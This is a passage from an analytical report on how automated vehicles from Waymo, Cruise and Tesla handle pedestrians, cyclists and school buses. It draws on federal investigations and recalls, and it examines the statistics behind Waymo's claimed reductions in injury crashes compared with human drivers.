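The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether Cruise's automated cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) records that Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five collisions, the car had taken evasive action. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had any automated cars on public roads.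 It therefore never published a finding on whether the cars had been careful enough before a collision.

### People hidden from view

In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the car had seconds of sensor data on the person it hit. In other collisions, the person is at first hidden from the car's sensors. In February 2024, a Waymo car hit a cyclist at a four-way stop in San Francisco. Waymo told reporters that the cyclist, who had minor scratches, had followed a truck through the intersection and turned left across the car's path. It said the car braked hard once the truck no longer hid the cyclist. By that account, the car had no track of the cyclist to forecast from until it was too late to avoid the collision, though it could have waited to see whether anyone was behind the truck.

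On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child, who had minor injuries, had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in those surroundings, including whether it kept to the speed limit. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation but no outcome.

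A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed here. Suppose a child comes into view at the edge of the SUV and runs at speed $u$ toward the car's path, which starts a distance $g$ from the SUV. In the worst case, the child would reach the path just as the car arrives. A car with speed $v$, braking delay $\tau$ and deceleration $a$ can then stop in time only if

$$\frac{g}{u} \ge \tau + \frac{v}{2a}$$

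If a child runs at 3 meters per second and the car has the same brakes as in the earlier stopping example, the car needs a gap of 3.7 meters at 25 mph, 2.6 meters at 15 mph and 2 meters at 10 mph. Streets with double-parked cars rarely leave that much room. A planner can still slow the car and keep it as far from the SUV as possible, but it has to do so before the sensors detect anyone. To do that, it needs a forecaster to estimate the probability that a child is behind the SUV, which none of the benchmark scores measure.

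### School buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights is a clear warning that children may step out from where a car can't detect them. US drivers must therefore follow a fixed rule rather than their own forecast. In Texas, for example, they must stop and wait until the lights turn off, whether or not they can see a child.

Waymo's cars began breaking this rule after the company released software in August 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new method, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The forecast was wrong, but the planner also prioritized clearing the way over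 staying stopped.

Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. It noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This ability protects a child already in view, but offers much less protection to a child who runs out from in front of the bus.

The fix didn't end the violations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one case from January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

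On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. A letter from NHTSA to Waymo mentions that the district had asked the company to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. If many resemble the January case, better forecasting would not have prevented them.

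### Federal inquiries into Tesla

Tesla's automated driving relies on cameras and has no LiDAR, but crashes of its cars are an imperfect test of what LiDAR adds. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating the company's driver-supervised system, Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. LiDAR would not necessarily have prevented these crashes, since fog and dust interfere with it too.

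In a newer inquiry, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, received in September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The evidence is three videos, and NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries. In October, NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, which covers an estimated 1,000 cars. If the allegation is true, the cars are most likely failing to recognize the zone or to plan correctly. Adding LiDAR would not by itself correct their choice of speed.

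### Waymo's injury crashes compared with human drivers'

A robotaxi can be involved in a crash that injures a cyclist even when no forecast of the cyclist could have prevented the injury. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. A human driver made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo car that had already stopped. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. The federal crash database includes reports like this one alongside reports of crashes in which the robotaxi was at fault.

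Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault when it compares its cars with human drivers. For more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84 percent fewer involving cyclists. The company's safety page has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. These are the latest figures from Waymo:

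| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals in the last column were calculated with the standard exact method for counts of rare events, treating the human figure as exact. They are wide because Waymo's counts are small, and the change for cyclists from 84 to 86 percent is well within them. Even at the lower ends of the intervals, the reductions are large. Waymo's cars had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 2.9 million miles for the human benchmark.

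To calculate the expected numbers, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. Because crash rates differ between neighborhoods, it weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Finally, it corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that federal rules require, which cover any crash in which someone alleges an injury.

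Waymo's researchers used the same method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in 2025. They found 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with cyclists. The results have therefore barely changed while the mileage has almost quintupled and the service has spread to new areas.

### Objections to the comparison

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected numbers would be about 63 pedestrian and 44 cyclist crashes, and the reductions would still be 89 and 80 percent. This matters because the correction raises the human figure by almost half and comes from a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

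A more serious objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers, and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would have fewer crashes than average. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap. The study doesn't separate out pedestrians or remove impaired drivers.

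The benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. Waymo's researchers found that crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison could favor either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars drive. The benchmark also doesn't account for how many pedestrians or cyclists a car meets per mile. For that to fully explain the pedestrian result, human drivers would have to meet pedestrians in dangerous situations about 13 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars do on similar streets, which is hard to believe.

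Some of Waymo's cars drive with nobody inside, so they have no occupants to injure. This could exaggerate the overall reduction in injuries, but it matters little for the figures on pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car. Those figures are affected more by Waymo's practice of counting only crashes in which something touches its car, which it follows to match police data on human drivers. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and falls without touching it is therefore missing from both the Waymo data and the human data.

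Waymo also does the analysis itself, but it publishes the crash identifiers, mileage and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculation. In the company's June 2026 announcement, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said that the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. A quote in a company announcement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

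The totals have two main limits. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. The totals also combine many software versions, so they can hide a fault that one version introduced. The school-bus fault lasted about two months in late 2025 and caused no collisions, so it did not affect the injury figures, although it exposed children to a risk that the law exists to prevent.

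### Why the totals can't isolate forecasting or LiDAR

In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, injury crashes involving only one vehicle fell by 97 percent, from an expected 72 to 2. These crashes typically involve a car leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, so avoiding them requires little or no forecasting of other people. Staying alert, keeping to the speed limit and never driving drunk could account for most of the reduction, and the same habits protect pedestrians.

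Pedestrian injury crashes fell by a factor of about 13, but the totals don't show how much of that drop came from better sensing and forecasting. Suppose lower speeds cut crashes by a factor of 2, constant attention by a further factor of 2.5, and better sensing and forecasting by a further 2.6. Multiplied together, these make 13. Factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 6.7 would give about the same total, but sensing and forecasting would then be by far the most important cause. The totals also fit many other explanations, including some that involve careful route choice or help from remote assistants.

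Any contribution LiDAR makes to forecasting is even harder to isolate, because LiDAR also helps the car locate itself and detect and track people. Even if LiDAR turned out to prevent many collisions, the reason could be better tracking rather than better use of posture.

In principle, Waymo could run two versions of its software, one with point-cloud input to the forecaster and one without, and compare their crashes. The trouble is that crashes are now too rare. If $n$ is the number of crashes with the first version and $R$ the ratio of the second version's crash rate to the first's, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference over equal mileage requires roughly

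$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\ln R}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Detecting an improvement that prevents half of the remaining pedestrian injury crashes would take about 49 crashes, or 1.9 billion miles with each version. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, driving both versions that far would take 18 years. Detecting a 10 percent improvement would take more than 500 years. A much larger fleet would shorten both times, but no company would knowingly keep the worse version on the road that long.

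Comparing Waymo with a camera-only company avoids that ethical problem but has other difficulties. A new fleet would need to drive about 9 million miles without a pedestrian injury crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate of such crashes is below Waymo's human benchmark. It would need about 116 million such miles to show that its rate is no higher than Waymo's observed rate. Those miles would also have to be driven on similar streets, at similar hours and without a human supervisor to prevent crashes.

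Even then, the two fleets would differ in their maps, training data, forecasters, planners and rules about when to slow down. Uber's test car and Cruise's robotaxi both had LiDAR, and each detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her. Waymo's cars also have LiDAR, so comparing Waymo with either company shows how much safety can differ between companies that use the same type of sensor. A safety gap between Waymo and Tesla could likewise come from those other differences, whether or not LiDAR contributes to it.
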